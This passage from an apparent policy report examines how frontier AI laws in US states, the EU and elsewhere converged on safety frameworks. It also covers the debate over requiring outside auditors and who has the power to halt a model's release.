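CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the similarities between frontier laws, and instead describes a "coevolution" in which the same people worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio backed California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University was a vice-chair of another working group and helped write the report that shaped California's next law. The same few companies also lobbied everywhere. CSIS adds that Biden's 2023 order, with its compute threshold, was the first influential text on frontier models, and that the EU's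 negotiators used it as a benchmark.

The analysis was written to persuade Washington to build on the state laws, which is easier if nobody thinks they came from Europe. But its lead writer, Laura Caroli, now works for a political group in the European Parliament and had little reason to play down the EU's influence. The dates support her account. For frontier models, influence ran in both directions. For hiring tools, nobody can test the Brussels effect yet, because complying in Europe still costs almost nothing. The first real evidence will come after December 2027, if vendors offer employers in Denver the documents and controls they had to produce for use in Paris.

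### Agreement on safety frameworks

CSIS compared nine texts on frontier models: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine require the developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often with parts removed), assess the dangers of each model and take steps to reduce them. Nearly all also call for protection against theft of the model.

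The American bills came to resemble each other as they lost their most disputed parts on the way to becoming law. California's SB 53 had already lost such parts when it passed, and the bills in New York and Massachusetts then moved quickly towards it, which CSIS calls a "lock-in effect". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York, though Illinois added the audits. The states therefore agree mostly on what large developers were prepared to accept and in many cases already did.

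The convergence is also limited. Six of the nine texts come from American states and none from an Asian government. China requires tests but no published framework, and Britain and Japan require neither. Even the texts that agree cover different harms. In the EU, a single death that a model helped to cause can be a reportable incident, while the American laws on frontier models mainly address catastrophes.

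A published framework may also be weak. CSIS reports that SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the best of them 34% and judged them all weak or very weak. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber attacks. Both groups want stricter rules, and their ratings predate the incidents of 2026. The ratings therefore do not measure current practice, but they do show why outside checks on companies' risk management matter.

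Legislators have gone back and forth on whether to require outside evaluators. Bengio argues for them because companies should not "grade their own homework". California added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York removed a similar requirement from its RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its auditor, who will check only whether a company follows its own framework. The EU's Code calls for outside evaluators but lets a company do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified experts.

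American developers may soon have auditors anyway. The six companies that signed Trump's accord are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If they keep to that schedule, voluntary audits will have started a year before the first compulsory ones. But the accord sets no penalties (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*), and an auditor whom a company can dismiss without penalty is in a weak position to report problems.

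The largest remaining difference is who can stop a release. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order it off the market, under a published law and subject to review by the EU's courts. Chinese officials can hold up a filing. In the United States, no state has adopted a ban on releasing dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would have created an emergency power similar to the Commission's, but for now officials must rely on persuasion and export controls. The Commission's power ends at the EU's borders. It could keep the model in the second table from customers in Paris, but the developer could still release it in Denver or use it inside its own laboratory.
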